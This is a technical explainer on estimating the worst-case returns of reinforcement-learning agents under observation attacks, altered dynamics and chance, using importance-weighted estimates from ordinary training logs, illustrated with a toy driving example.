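# Estimating worst-case returns from ordinary training data in reinforcement learning

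## Returns, attackers and three meanings of worst case

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Researchers have used it to play video games, control robots and drive cars. An agent that does well in training can still fail badly afterwards if someone tampers with its sensors or the world changes. Robust reinforcement learning is the study of agents that still perform well despite such problems. Many of its methods require an estimate of what the agent would earn in the worst case the designer is willing to consider, which ordinary training does not directly supply. One way to get it is to train a second program, an attacker, against the agent and measure how far the agent's earnings fall, but this takes a lot of computation. The alternative is to estimate the number from records of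 ordinary training, in which there was no attacker.

"Worst case" has three meanings in this literature, and a method built for one may be useless for the others. A toy example of a car on a road with a ditch beside it is enough to distinguish them.

### The decision process

The standard model of an agent's task is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each step, and a transition kernel $p(s'|s,a)$, which gives the probability of each next state $s'$ when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend on the present state and action only, whatever came before. A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. The agent's policy $\pi(a|s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Running the policy produces a trajectory of states, actions and rewards $r_0, r_1, r_2,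 \dots$, and the return of that trajectory is the discounted sum

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

In the toy example, the car starts on the road. At each step, the policy steers with probability 0.9 or lets the car drift with probability 0.1. Steering keeps the car in its lane and earns a reward of 1. Drifting puts the car in the ditch, where it stays and earns 0. The discount factor is 0.9.

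The value $V(s)$ of a state is the expected return from that state onwards. For the road it satisfies $V = 0.9\,(1 + 0.9\,V)$, since with probability 0.9 the car earns 1 and faces the same road again one step later. The solution, $V = 0.9/0.19 \approx 4.74$, is the nominal value, meaning the value without any attack or change.

The action value $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return when the agent takes action $a$ first and follows its policy from then on. Steering has an action value of $1 + 0.9 \times 4.74 \approx 5.26$, and drifting has 0. The advantage $A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$ measures how much better or worse an action is than the policy's average. Steering has an advantage of about 0.53 and drifting one of about −4.74. Drifting loses roughly nine times as much as steering gains, which suggests why small changes in the policy can do large damage here.

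Data are on-policy when the policy under study collected them, and off-policy when another policy did, such as an older version of the same agent. The policy that collected the data is the behaviour policy, and the policy whose return is being estimated is the target policy. Data from undisturbed driving are off-policy when used to estimate how the car would perform with its sensors under attack, even though the agent's network is the same in both cases.

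Most robust training methods for continuous control build on proximal policy optimisation (PPO), introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). PPO collects a batch of trajectories with the current policy $\pi_{\text{old}}$, estimates the advantage $\hat A_t$ of each recorded action, and computes the probability ratio $\varrho_t = \pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)/\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t|s_t)$, where $\theta$ denotes the network parameters being trained. It then adjusts $\theta$ to raise the average of $\min\big(\varrho_t \hat A_t,\ \text{clip}(\varrho_t, 1-\eta, 1+\eta)\,\hat A_t\big)$, where "clip" limits the ratio to the range from $1-\eta$ to $1+\eta$. For example, suppose $\eta = 0.2$ and the ratio is 1.5. If the action's advantage is +1, the term is only 1.2, and making the action more likely does not increase it. If the advantage is −1, the term is the full −1.5. The objective is thus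 a pessimistic version of the unclipped one. Clipping lets PPO make several passes over the same batch, as *A Comprehensive Survey of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes. It removes the incentive for large changes but does not prevent them, and *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) warns against treating it as a safety guarantee. The same text explains that, at a fixed state, the ratio reweights samples from the old policy so that they estimate averages under the new one. A single-step ratio does not correct for the different states that the new policy would have reached.

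### An attacker on the observations

Most of this work uses the attack model from *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020). An attacker is a rule $\nu$ that replaces the true state $s$ with another state $\nu(s)$ before the agent observes it. The agent then draws its action from $\pi(\cdot|\nu(s))$, but the environment transitions from $s$ as usual. For example, a false GPS reading does not move a car, but it can lead the driver to make a dangerous turn.

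The attacker may only show the agent states from a set $B(s)$ around the true state $s$. This set usually contains every observation whose coordinates each differ from those of $s$ by at most $\varepsilon$, the attack budget. Zhang and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ to 0.05 or 0.075 on normalised observations in their PPO experiments on simulated walking robots, and to 1/255 of a pixel's brightness range in their Atari experiments. The attacker can use the full budget at every step.

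A fixed policy and a fixed attacker together form a single policy, $\pi(a|\nu(s))$, called the attacked policy. So an agent under attack behaves exactly like a different, worse agent that observes everything correctly in the same environment. The attacker therefore cannot change what any action does. In a given state, it can only make the agent take actions that the agent would take at some observation within the budget, which are called the reachable actions.

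Suppose that on the road the policy steers with probability 0.9 when it observes the true state, and that its lowest probability of steering at any observation within $\varepsilon$ of the true state is 0.7. If an attacker shows it the observation with the lowest probability at every step, the value satisfies $V = 0.7\,(1 + 0.9\,V)$, so $V = 0.7/0.37 \approx 1.89$. This is the policy's worst-case return, the lowest expected return that any allowed attacker can force on it.

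The road has only one state that matters, so the worst attacker is obvious. In general an attacker has to choose an observation for every state, and a choice that does little harm now may lead the agent somewhere far worse later. Zhang and colleagues proved that this search is itself an ordinary Markov decision process, with the attacker in the agent's role. Its states are the true states $s$. An action is the choice of an observation $\hat s$ from $B(s)$. The transition probabilities fold the fixed policy into the environment,

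$$\hat p(s'|s,\hat s) = \sum_a \pi(a|\hat s)\,p(s'|s,a),$$

and the attacker's reward is the agent's reward with its sign reversed. (A large penalty rules out observations outside $B(s)$.) The best policy in this process is the best attacker on $\pi$. Known facts about decision processes then carry over: under mild conditions a best attacker exists, it does not need to randomise, and it is the worst possible one from every starting state at once.

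The worst-case value obeys a recursion of its own:

$$V(s) = \min_{\hat s \in B(s)} \sum_a \pi(a|\hat s) \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\,\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\big].$$

Anyone who knows the transition kernel can start from zero and apply the right-hand side repeatedly. Each sweep multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$. On the road, the successive values are 0.70, 1.14, 1.42 and so on, converging to 1.89.

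The result requires a fixed policy that acts on the current observation alone. If the designer also wants to choose the policy, there need not be a single memoryless policy that is best in every state under attack. Zhang and colleagues showed this with a process that has three states and two actions. The best nominal policy has a value of 100 in every state, but an attacker who can show any state in place of any other reduces that to 0. A policy that chooses either action with equal probability in every state has a nominal value of only 50, but the attack does not reduce it, because the policy's behaviour does not depend on what it observes. Estimating the worst case of a given policy is still a well-posed problem even where "the most robust policy" does not exist.

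### What it costs to find the attacker

The recursion contains $p(s'|s,a)$, which is unknown in most applications. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, avoided this problem by training the attacker as a reinforcement-learning agent. At each step, the attacker network proposes a change to the observation, and the algorithm reduces the change to fit the budget. The victim then acts on the altered observation in the real environment. The algorithm records the true state, the proposed change, the negative of the reward and the next state, and PPO updates the attacker after a batch of such steps. The method doesn't need access to the inside of the victim's network, but it must run the victim under attack for as long as the attacker takes to learn, and none of those steps come from the victim's own training.

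These attackers can lower returns far more than random noise does. On Ant, a four-legged simulated robot, an agent trained with ordinary PPO scored 5,687 without attack and 5,261 under random noise of the same size. An earlier attack, which followed the gradient of a learned value function, lowered the score to 268. The learned attacker lowered it to −872, meaning the robot moved in the wrong direction. A test with random noise can therefore reveal very little about the worst case.

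A learned attacker also gives only an upper bound on the worst-case return, because training may have missed a stronger attacker. Evaluators therefore train many attackers for each agent. Zhang and colleagues trained 100 to 200 per agent, with different settings, and kept the lowest score. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) used 2,328 per agent in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, and their evaluation of six training methods took about 8,292 CPU-hours per environment.

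That much work is needed for agents that have finished training. During training more is needed, because the agent changes with every update and the attacker has to catch up. Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2025), in *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*, say that training agent and attacker in turns takes twice the usual number of environment steps. They also explain that the approach has stayed with on-policy algorithms such as PPO because the attacker learns from trajectories of one fixed agent, which go out of date as soon as the agent is updated. The attacker's task may even be harder than the agent's, as Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022) point out in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*. In the scheme of Zhang and colleagues, the attacker has to choose a change for every coordinate of the observation. That means 111 changes in Ant, and in Atari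 games it would mean one for every pixel.

### Why one step at a time is not enough

Measuring an attack's effect on a single step can understate the loss from repeated attacks. Such measures include how much the agent's action probabilities shift when its observation moves within the budget, and how much an attack lowers the immediate reward. Neither measure requires modelling an attacker that plans ahead. In the road example, an attack on a single step lowers the expected reward of that step from 0.9 to 0.7, a loss of 22 per cent. If the attacker strikes only at the first step, the value is $0.7\,(1 + 0.9 \times 4.74) \approx 3.68$, which is also 22 per cent below the nominal 4.74. Attacking every step lowers the value to 1.89, a loss of 60 per cent.

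The ditch causes the extra damage. The chance that the car is still on the road after ten steps is about 35 per cent without attack and under 3 per cent with an attack on every step. If the ditch is replaced by a grass verge from which the car returns to the road at the next step, a slip loses only one reward. The nominal value is then 9, and the value under constant attack is 7. The policy is the same on both roads, and so is its sensitivity to false observations, since the attack moves 0.2 of probability from steering to drifting in either case. A measure based only on the policy's output therefore cannot distinguish the two roads, although the long-run loss is 22 per cent beside the verge and 60 per cent beside the ditch.

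Zhang and colleagues did prove a link between single steps and the long run. The loss in value under the best attacker is at most

$$2\left[1 + \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right] R_{\max}\, D,$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest absolute reward and $D$ is the largest shift in action probabilities, as total variation distance, that any allowed change of observation can cause. The bound justifies training the policy to react little to small changes, and if $D$ is zero the attacker has no power at all. As an estimate it is weak. For the road, $R_{\max}$ is 1 and $D$ is 0.2, so the bound comes to 36.4. The actual loss is 2.84, and no policy on this road could have a value above 10 in the first place.

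Other measures partly account for long-term effects. Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, proposed a greedy worst-case reward for agents with a finite set of actions. At each step it computes which actions some observation within the budget might trigger, makes the agent take the one its own policy ranks lowest, and adds up the rewards. The total therefore reflects the bad states that earlier choices lead to, and they report that it is a good estimate of the reward under the worst sequence of attacks. But the action the policy ranks lowest at a given step need not be the one with the worst future. The procedure also has to run in the environment, so it does not save any interaction.

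Planning matters for the agent too. Nakanishi and colleagues give the example of two bridges over a valley, one short and narrow, the other long and wide. The short bridge is better when the driver can see clearly, but the wide one may be better in fog. On the narrow bridge, a driver might respond to fog with only a tiny twitch of the wheel, which a step-by-step measure would hardly register. To learn to take the wide bridge instead, an agent needs an estimate that includes what happens after the twitch.

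This weakness can exist even without a neural network. Zhang and colleagues trained an agent on a small grid with a target worth +1 and traps worth −1, and stored its policy in a table, which left no approximation error to exploit. The agent reached the target when it was not attacked, but an attacker who could only misreport its position as an adjacent cell repeatedly made it step into a trap.

### Altered dynamics and bad luck

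A second line of work drops the assumption that the environment behaves as it did in training, and takes the worst case over the environment itself. The agent still observes the true state and acts on it, but the transition kernel may be any member of an uncertainty set of kernels around the nominal one. This model is called the robust Markov decision process, and Nakanishi and colleagues trace it to papers from 2005. Zhang and colleagues recommend it for cases where nobody is deceiving the agent but physical parameters of its body or surroundings, such as mass or length, have changed.

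Suppose the road is wet, so that steering fails and puts the car in the ditch two times in nine. A driver who steers with probability 0.9 then stays on the road with probability $0.9 \times 7/9 = 0.7$. The value is 1.89, the same as under false observations, although the cause is different. Consider a second driver who steers with certainty at every observation within the budget. An attacker who falsifies observations cannot change this driver's actions, so the driver keeps the full nominal value of 10. The wet road still lowers the value to about 2.59.

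In the third meaning, the worst case comes from chance alone. Even with correct observations and the nominal kernel, returns vary from one trajectory to the next, and someone who gets only one trajectory may care more about the bad ones than about the average. The usual measure is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the mean return over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes, measured by probability.

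For the first driver on the dry road with no attacker, 10 per cent of trajectories end in the ditch at the first step and have a return of 0. Another 9 per cent end there at the second step, with a return of 1. Those that end at the third step have a return of 1.9. The worst 20 per cent consist of the first two groups and one percentage point from the next, so

$$\text{CVaR}_{0.2} = \frac{0.10 \times 0 + 0.09 \times 1 + 0.01 \times 1.9}{0.20} = 0.545.$$

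CVaR is 0 at a fraction of 10 per cent and equals the nominal value, 4.74, at 100 per cent. The second driver, who always steers, gets a return of 10 on every trajectory when the road is dry.

| Expected or tail return on the road | Steers with probability 0.9 | Always steers |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal value | 4.74 | 10 |
| Altered observations, every step | 1.89 | 10 |
| Altered dynamics, steering fails 2 times in 9 | 1.89 | 2.59 |
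| Unlucky tail, CVaR at 20 per cent | 0.545 | 10 |

The first driver's tail figure can lie below the worst-case return under attack because the worst-case return is still an average. It is the mean return under the worst attacker, taken over all the remaining randomness, while CVaR involves no attacker and averages only the worst outcomes. In general, neither bounds the other. Liang and colleagues distinguish attacks from risk differently, noting that the environment's randomness is there whatever policy the agent has learned, whereas an attacker can adapt to the policy and strike where it is weak.

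Robustness tests also use CVaR, but over a different population. Andam and colleagues train many attackers against one agent, record the return under each, and average the returns under the most damaging few per cent of attackers. This average describes how the agent performs against strong attackers, and a low value does not indicate how often the agent would get low returns by chance if nobody attacked it.

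## What ordinary trajectories must contain

Records of undisturbed driving contain no attacks, so it may seem that they cannot reveal what an attack would cost. They can, because an attacker on the observations changes only how often the agent takes each action in each state. The probability of a trajectory $\tau$ is a product of separate factors,

$$p(\tau) = p(s_0)\prod_t \pi(a_t|s_t)\,p(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t).$$

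Under an attacker $\nu$, the factor $\pi(a_t|s_t)$ becomes $\pi(a_t|\nu(s_t))$. Nothing else changes, so dividing the attacked probability by the nominal one cancels everything except the policy:

$$w(\tau) = \prod_t \frac{\pi(a_t|\nu(s_t))}{\pi(a_t|s_t)}.$$

Multiplying each recorded return by its importance weight and averaging gives, in expectation, the return under attack. Anyone who has the agent's network can compute both probabilities in the weight without knowing the transition kernel. Andam and colleagues build their estimator on this identity.

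In the road example, an attack lowers the probability of steering from 0.9 to 0.7. Each recorded steering action therefore has a weight of 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78, and each recorded drift has a weight of 0.3/0.1, or 3. The car steers twice in a row in 81 per cent of the undisturbed trajectories. Multiplying 0.81 by the square of the steering weight gives 0.49, the probability that the car steers twice in a row under attack.

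Data identify a quantity if it has the same value in every environment that would generate those data. If the data identify the return under each allowed attacker, they also identify the worst-case return, which is the lowest of those returns. This argument relies on several premises, each of which can fail.

### Coverage

Every action that the attacked agent may take must have positive probability in the data. For example, suppose a driver always steers when the observations are true, but steers with probability 0.7 at the most damaging observation within the budget. The log contains only rewards of 1, whether the road runs beside a ditch or a grass verge, but the worst-case return is 1.89 beside the ditch and 7 beside the verge. No method can tell the two cases apart from the log, however long it is.

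Importance weighting still produces an estimate. Multiplying each reward by the weights of the actions up to that step gives $0.7 + 0.9 \times 0.7^2 + \dots \approx 1.89$ on both roads. This in effect counts the missing trajectories as having earned nothing, which is correct here only because the reward in the ditch is 0. If drifting and every later step in the ditch gave a reward of −1 instead, the true worst-case return would be about −6.2, but the estimate would still be 1.89.

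*Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang and Li, 2015) uses the fact that importance weights have an expected value of 1. An average far below 1 is therefore a sign that the data is missing something. For this driver, the weights average 0.7 after one step and 0.03 after ten. The sign isn't conclusive, because a small sample can also have a low average when it happens to lack a few rare trajectories with large weights.

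The data only need to cover reachable actions, so a small attack budget makes the condition easier to meet. States need no separate condition, because the attacked and unattacked agents start in the same place and the same action leads to the same next states for both. If the data cover every reachable action in every state along the way, they also cover every state the attacked agent can reach.

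Agents for continuous control usually draw each action from a normal distribution centred on the network's output. This gives every action a positive density, so coverage holds formally, but it may be of little use in practice. Suppose an attacker can move the centre by four standard deviations in some direction. The unattacked agent would choose an action that far out about 3 times in 100,000. Andam and colleagues train each agent for 2 million steps, so about 60 steps would include such an action, scattered over all the states the agent visits. An attacker who intervenes at every step produces long runs of these actions, but the log would almost certainly not contain even two in a row.

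### Probabilities and states in the log

The denominator of each weight is the probability with which the agent chose the recorded action. PPO needs this number for its own update, so the training program has it. A log of human driving does not include it. Nor does a store of old transitions from hundreds of versions of a policy, unless someone noted which version acted. (Mixing versions is harmless in itself: Jiang and Li assume one fixed behaviour policy for simplicity but say that their analysis extends easily to several.)

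An analyst can estimate missing probabilities, but the errors compound. Suppose the first driver drifts 10 per cent of the time but the analyst estimates 5 per cent. The estimated reward for the first step under attack is then 0.66 instead of 0.70, or 5 per cent too low, and the estimated return is 1.64 instead of 1.89, or 13 per cent too low. The analyst can instead fit a model of the environment or a value function and compute the attacked return from that, which requires no behaviour probabilities. Jiang and Li warn that such a fit has its own bias if the chosen class of functions cannot represent the truth, and that the size of this bias generally cannot be determined from the data.

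The numerator has a condition too. Jiang and Li point out that the estimate is unbiased only if the target policy does not depend on the trajectories used in the estimate. A search for the worst attacker violates this condition if it uses those same trajectories. If 100 attackers are equally harmful, their estimated returns will still scatter around the true one, and picking the lowest makes the agent look less robust than it is. An analyst can avoid this by using half of the data to choose the attacker and the other half to evaluate it, although the chosen attacker may not be the worst.

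The log must also contain the true states, because the attack budget limits how far an observation may be from the true state. This is usually no problem in a simulator without attacks, but logs from adversarial training can lack the true states. In the scheme Andam and colleagues describe, which trains the agent and attacker in turns, the agent's training data contain the altered observations instead of the true states. An analyst who applied a budget of $\varepsilon$ around those observations would include some observations up to $2\varepsilon$ from the true state and exclude others within $\varepsilon$ of it.

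A harder problem arises when the person or program that collected the data acted on information that the log omits. Suppose that drifting is harmless in calm air but puts the car in the ditch during a gust. A human driver can feel the wind and drifts only when it is calm. If the log doesn't record the wind, drifting will always appear harmless, and an attacked agent that drifts at random moments will look safe. Statisticians call this confounding. *A Minimax Learning Approach to Off-Policy Evaluation* (2021) proposes estimators for confounded processes, but they require the analyst to estimate additional "bridge functions" from the data.

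An agent's own training log avoids this problem if it records every input to the network, because the network acted only on those inputs. The attacker may still have information that the log lacks. For example, an attacker that can sense the wind could falsify observations only during gusts, and a log without wind data gives no basis for estimating the damage.

### Unchanged dynamics

Steering fails two times in nine on the wet road. The dry-road log contains no steering failures, and reweighting the driver's actions cannot create any. The identity at the start of this section depends on the transition probabilities cancelling, and they do not cancel here because they differ between the two roads.

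Bennett, Kallus and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Evaluation in Robust Markov Decision Processes*, estimate the worst-case value of a policy over altered transition kernels from transitions recorded under the nominal one. They emphasise that the problem remains "off-data" even when the policy under study collected the data. In ordinary evaluation, one could then simply average the recorded returns. Here the average gives only the nominal return, because the same policy can visit a quite different mix of states under an altered kernel, just as the same driver ends up in the ditch much sooner on a wet road.

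The analyst can compute the weight for an attack on observations, because both probabilities in it come from the agent's network. For altered dynamics, the weight would be a ratio of transition probabilities, and the analyst knows the nominal ones only through samples.

Bennett and colleagues make the problem solvable by limiting the changes. A kernel $U$ belongs to their uncertainty set if, for every transition,

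$$\frac{1}{\Lambda(s,a)} \le \frac{U(s'|s,a)}{P(s'|s,a)} \le \Lambda(s,a),$$

where $P$ is the nominal kernel and the user chooses $\Lambda \ge 1$. (For continuous states, the ratio is one of densities.) This means that an allowed kernel can make recorded kinds of transition more or less frequent but cannot introduce new ones. If steering always works on the dry road, then the wet road is outside the set, however large $\Lambda$ is. If steering already fails one time in a hundred on the dry road, a $\Lambda$ of about 22 is enough to include it. Within the set, the nominal transitions do determine the worst case, by a formula that a later section explains.

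### An attacker without memory

Zhang and colleagues' proof that the worst attacker needs no memory assumes that the attacker's budget renews at every step and that the agent acts only on its current observation. Either assumption can fail. If the attacker can attack only once per trajectory, the worst-case return is 3.68, which results from an attack on the first step, and the constant-attack figure of 1.89 is far too pessimistic. A rule that assigns one false observation to each state cannot describe this attacker, because the car is in the same state at every step until it drifts. Including the number of remaining attacks in the state solves this problem.

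An agent with memory can cause the opposite error. If it averages its last few observations, a false one continues to affect its actions after the attack has passed. An analyst who falsifies only the current observation, and leaves the earlier true ones in the agent's memory, will underestimate the damage. The analyst can still compute correct trajectory weights, but only by running the whole altered sequence through the network.

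Memory also matters when the dynamics are altered. Bennett and colleagues assume that hidden influences are independent from one step to the next. They cite an earlier result that hidden influences with memory can change a policy's value by an amount that grows exponentially with the horizon, the number of steps in a trajectory.

### Exploration noise

Randomness in an agent's actions during training lets the agent try different things and gives the estimate the coverage it needs. But Liang and colleagues note that practitioners usually switch it off after training, so the agent acts deterministically. An estimate from noisy trajectories therefore concerns a different policy from the one tested without noise. Andam and colleagues reweight trajectories from a noisy policy, but a sample configuration they print for one of their attacks has the agent act without noise.

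The gap can be large, and it can be in either direction. Suppose steering is a continuous number and the car goes into the ditch whenever this number falls below zero. The network outputs a mean, and training adds normally distributed noise to it. Let the mean be 1.28 standard deviations above zero when the observation is true and 0.52 under the most damaging false observation. The car then stays on the road with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7, as before, and the worst-case return is 1.89. Without noise, the action equals the mean, which is above zero in both cases, so the car never leaves the road and the worst-case return is 10.

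If the attacker pushes the mean slightly further, to 0.1 standard deviations below zero, the car with noise has a 46 per cent chance of surviving each step, and the worst-case return is 0.79. Without noise, the first attack always puts the car in the ditch, and the return is 0. So the noisy estimate is too low when the attacked mean is on the safe side of the edge and too high when it is on the other side.

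Reducing the noise in training brings the two policies closer together but weakens coverage. In the first case above, the attacker moves the mean by about 0.76 standard deviations. With a quarter of the standard deviation, the same movement is about 3 standard deviations, and the log will contain few actions like those of the attacked agent.

When actions are continuous, importance weights cannot correct for the difference between a noiseless policy and the noisy policy that collected the data. The noiseless policy takes one exact action in each state, and a log of noisy actions will practically never contain it. Importance weights do work with a short list of discrete actions, since exact matches occur. Liang and colleagues instead define the worst-case value for the deterministic policy used in tests and learn it from transitions that the noisy policy collected. This needs no exact matches,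 but it depends on the learned function giving sensible values for actions between the recorded ones.

### How much data the argument needs

Even when all the premises hold, identification guarantees the right answer only with unlimited data. Several theorems establish limits on what can be estimated from a finite sample.

Jiang and Li consider the case in which the analyst assumes as little as possible about the environment. Observations and actions are discrete, and the only reward comes at the end of a trajectory of $H$ steps. There is no Markov property, so the "state" is the entire history. They prove that any unbiased estimate from a single trajectory has a variance of at least

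$$\sum_{t=1}^{H+1} \mathbb{E}\big[\,w_{1:t-1}^2\,\text{Var}_t\big(V(s_t)\big)\big],$$

where $w_{1:t-1}$ is the product of the weights of the first $t-1$ actions and $\text{Var}_t$ is the variance given the history before $s_t$. With $n$ independent trajectories, the bound is $n$ times smaller. Their own estimator, which combines importance weights with an estimate of the action value, reaches the bound if that estimate is perfect.

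The bound comes from randomness in the environment, which no unbiased method can remove without further assumptions. If the starting state is fixed and each action has only one possible outcome, as on the dry road, the bound is zero. But reaching the bound requires the action values under attack, and anyone who knew those would not need an estimate. The theorem does not cover biased estimators, which may trade a small systematic error for much lower variance.

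The limit is milder if different histories can lead to the same state. For this case, Jiang and Li prove a second bound that replaces the product of weights with a single ratio. The ratio is how often the target policy reaches a given state and action, divided by how often the behaviour policy does. In the example of the road with the grass verge, the product of weights after ten drifts in a row is $3^{10}$, or 59,049. But the car is back on the road after each drift, whatever happened before, so the ratio for drifting at the tenth step is still 3.

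Exploiting such structure in a large environment requires fitting a value function, which brings different obstacles. *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?* (Wang, Foster and Kakade, 2020) makes two generous assumptions. The first, realisability, is that the action values of every policy are exact linear combinations of $d$ known features. The second is that the data cover all directions in feature space as evenly as possible. In supervised learning, which corresponds to a horizon of one step, a modest sample would then be enough. For a horizon of $H$ steps, the paper proves that any algorithm may need on the order of $(d/2)^H$ samples to estimate a policy's value to within a constant error. With eight features, that is about a million samples for 10 steps and a trillion for 20.

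The proof uses an environment in which each step has $d/2$ ordinary states and one special state that never occurs in the data. The special state's features are a combination of the ordinary states' features, so linearity fixes its value at $\sqrt{d/2}$ times theirs. The target policy starts in the special state of the first step, and this multiplication repeats at every step through the last. At the last step, the ordinary states give rewards of +1 or −1 with an average of either zero or $(d/2)^{-H/2}$, which makes the policy's value either 0 or 1. An algorithm needs about $(d/2)^H$ samples of these rewards to tell the two cases apart.

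Covering all features is thus a weaker condition than covering every state and action that the target policy visits. An agent's own trajectories would include the special states if the agent started in them, so this construction does not apply directly to an attack on observations with good coverage. But Wang and colleagues also prove an exponential bound for data collected by a fixed policy, under a weaker form of realisability.

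*Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) assumes concentrability instead of coverage of features. Concentrability means that no state-action pair is much more likely under a policy of interest than in the data. The paper shows that concentrability and realisability together are not enough for efficient learning when the number of states is very large. This holds even with a horizon of three steps, and it also applies to evaluating a given policy. A second theorem shows that the conditions remain insufficient when the data come from an actual policy or a mixture of policies.

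These theorems concern the hardest environments that fit their assumptions, and they no longer apply under strong enough assumptions. Wang and colleagues describe two that suffice in the linear case. The first is completeness, which requires that when any function in the chosen class is used to compute the expected reward plus the value of the next state, the result is also in the class. This is hard to check for a neural network trained as a worst-case critic. The second is a small shift between the data and the target policy. Their error bound contains a factor $C_h \ge 1$ for each step $h$, which measures how far the target policy's features go beyond those in the data, and the squared error grows with the product of these factors. A small attack budget should keep each factor close to 1, but a long horizon can undo the benefit. If every factor is 1.01, the product over 1,000 steps is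 about 21,000.

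## Importance weights and the growth of variance with the horizon

The weighted average of recorded returns equals the return under attack only in expectation. With a finite number of trajectories it can be far off, because each weight is a product of one factor per step, and a product of many factors varies enormously between trajectories. The four standard versions of the estimator differ in how much this variation affects the result.

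### Four estimators

Suppose a log holds $N$ trajectories of $T$ steps each. Let $W_t$ be the product of a trajectory's importance weights through step $t$, so that $W_{T-1}$ is the weight $w(\tau)$ of the whole trajectory.

Ordinary importance sampling multiplies each return by the weight of the whole trajectory:

$$\hat J_{\text{ord}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} W^{(i)}_{T-1}\,G^{(i)}.$$

This estimator is unbiased, meaning its expected value is correct for any number of trajectories. It is also consistent, meaning it converges to the correct value as $N$ grows.

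Actions taken late in a trajectory cannot affect an early reward, so their weights only add noise to it. Precup, Sutton and Singh (2000), in *Eligibility Traces for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, introduced per-decision importance sampling, which weights each reward by the actions up to that step:

$$\hat J_{\text{PD}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\, W^{(i)}_t\, r^{(i)}_t.$$

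They proved that this estimator is also unbiased and consistent. In any state, the average weight of the next action is $\sum_a \pi(a|s)\,\pi(a|\nu(s))/\pi(a|s) = 1$. Therefore, given the history up to step $t$, the product of all later factors has an expected value of 1, so leaving it out does not change the expected value of the term.

Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of by $N$:

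$$\hat J_{\text{W}} = \frac{\sum_i W^{(i)}_{T-1}\,G^{(i)}}{\sum_i W^{(i)}_{T-1}}.$$

In the weighted estimator, a trajectory with a huge weight enlarges both the numerator and the denominator, and the estimate always lies between the lowest and highest recorded returns. The unweighted estimators can produce values outside the range of possible returns, as Chandak, Niekum and colleagues point out in *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation*. The weighted estimator is consistent but biased. With a single trajectory, the weight cancels and the estimate equals the recorded return. In small samples, the estimate is therefore biased towards the nominal return, which makes the agent look more robust than it is.

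The weighted per-decision estimator combines both ideas. Andam and colleagues use a version that divides by the sum of the weights separately at each step:

$$\hat J_{\text{WPD}} = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\,\frac{\sum_i W^{(i)}_t\, r^{(i)}_t}{\sum_i W^{(i)}_t}.$$

It too is biased but consistent. Precup and colleagues had proposed a different version, which adds the weighted rewards of all steps and divides once by the sum of the discounted weights. This version converges to an average reward per step and not to a return, although they described it as consistent. For example, when there is no attack, every weight is 1, and an agent that earns 0.9 per step for ten steps has an undiscounted return of 9, but the formula gives 0.9.

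### Ten steps beside a grass verge

The road with the grass verge shows how the variance grows. The figures for it, and those for the robot further on, are arithmetic for invented cases and not published measurements. Without discounting, the return over ten steps is 9 in the nominal case and 7 when an attack lowers the probability of steering to 0.7 at every step. With weights of 7/9 for steering and 3 for a slip, the mean squared weight per step is

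$$0.9 \times \left(\tfrac{7}{9}\right)^2 + 0.1 \times 3^2 = \tfrac{13}{9} \approx 1.44.$$

The steps are independent, so the mean squared weight of a whole trajectory is $(13/9)^{10}$, or about 40. For 100 steps it would be about $10^{16}$.

If no return exceeds $G_{\max}$ in absolute value, the mean squared weight, $\mathbb{E}[W_{T-1}^2]$, limits the variance of the ordinary estimate to at most $G_{\max}^2\,\mathbb{E}[W_{T-1}^2]/N$. It also determines the effective sample size, $N/\mathbb{E}[W_{T-1}^2]$, which is the number of equally weighted trajectories that would be about as informative. A thousand trajectories from the verge road have an effective sample size of about 25.

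Even 25 is too high, because the formula assumes that weights and returns are unrelated. On this road, the trajectories with the most slips have the largest weights, and their returns are far from 7. For example, a trajectory with five slips has a weight of about 69 and a return of 5, so it enters the ordinary average as 346, although no return can exceed 10. About three trajectories in 2,000 have five slips, and each one in a log of 1,000 adds 0.35 to the estimate.

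| Estimator, 1,000 trajectories, true value 7 | Bias | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | 0.78 |
| Weighted | about +0.13 | about 0.71 |
| Per-decision | 0 | 0.36 |
| Weighted per-decision | about +0.04 | about 0.21 |

The figures for the weighted estimators are large-sample approximations. An estimate from a thousand trajectories recorded under the attack itself would have a standard error of 0.05. The ordinary weighted estimate is thus about as precise as one from 4 such trajectories, and the weighted per-decision estimate as one from 50. Both weighted estimates are biased upwards, towards the nominal return.

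This growth depends on the agent being able to recover from slips. If a ditch replaces the verge, later actions make no difference after the first slip, so the analyst can stop multiplying there. Each trajectory's weight then contains at most one factor of 3, and the mean squared weight stays below 2 however long the horizon is. Multiplying ratios becomes a problem in tasks where an agent can deviate many times and carry on, as a walking robot does.

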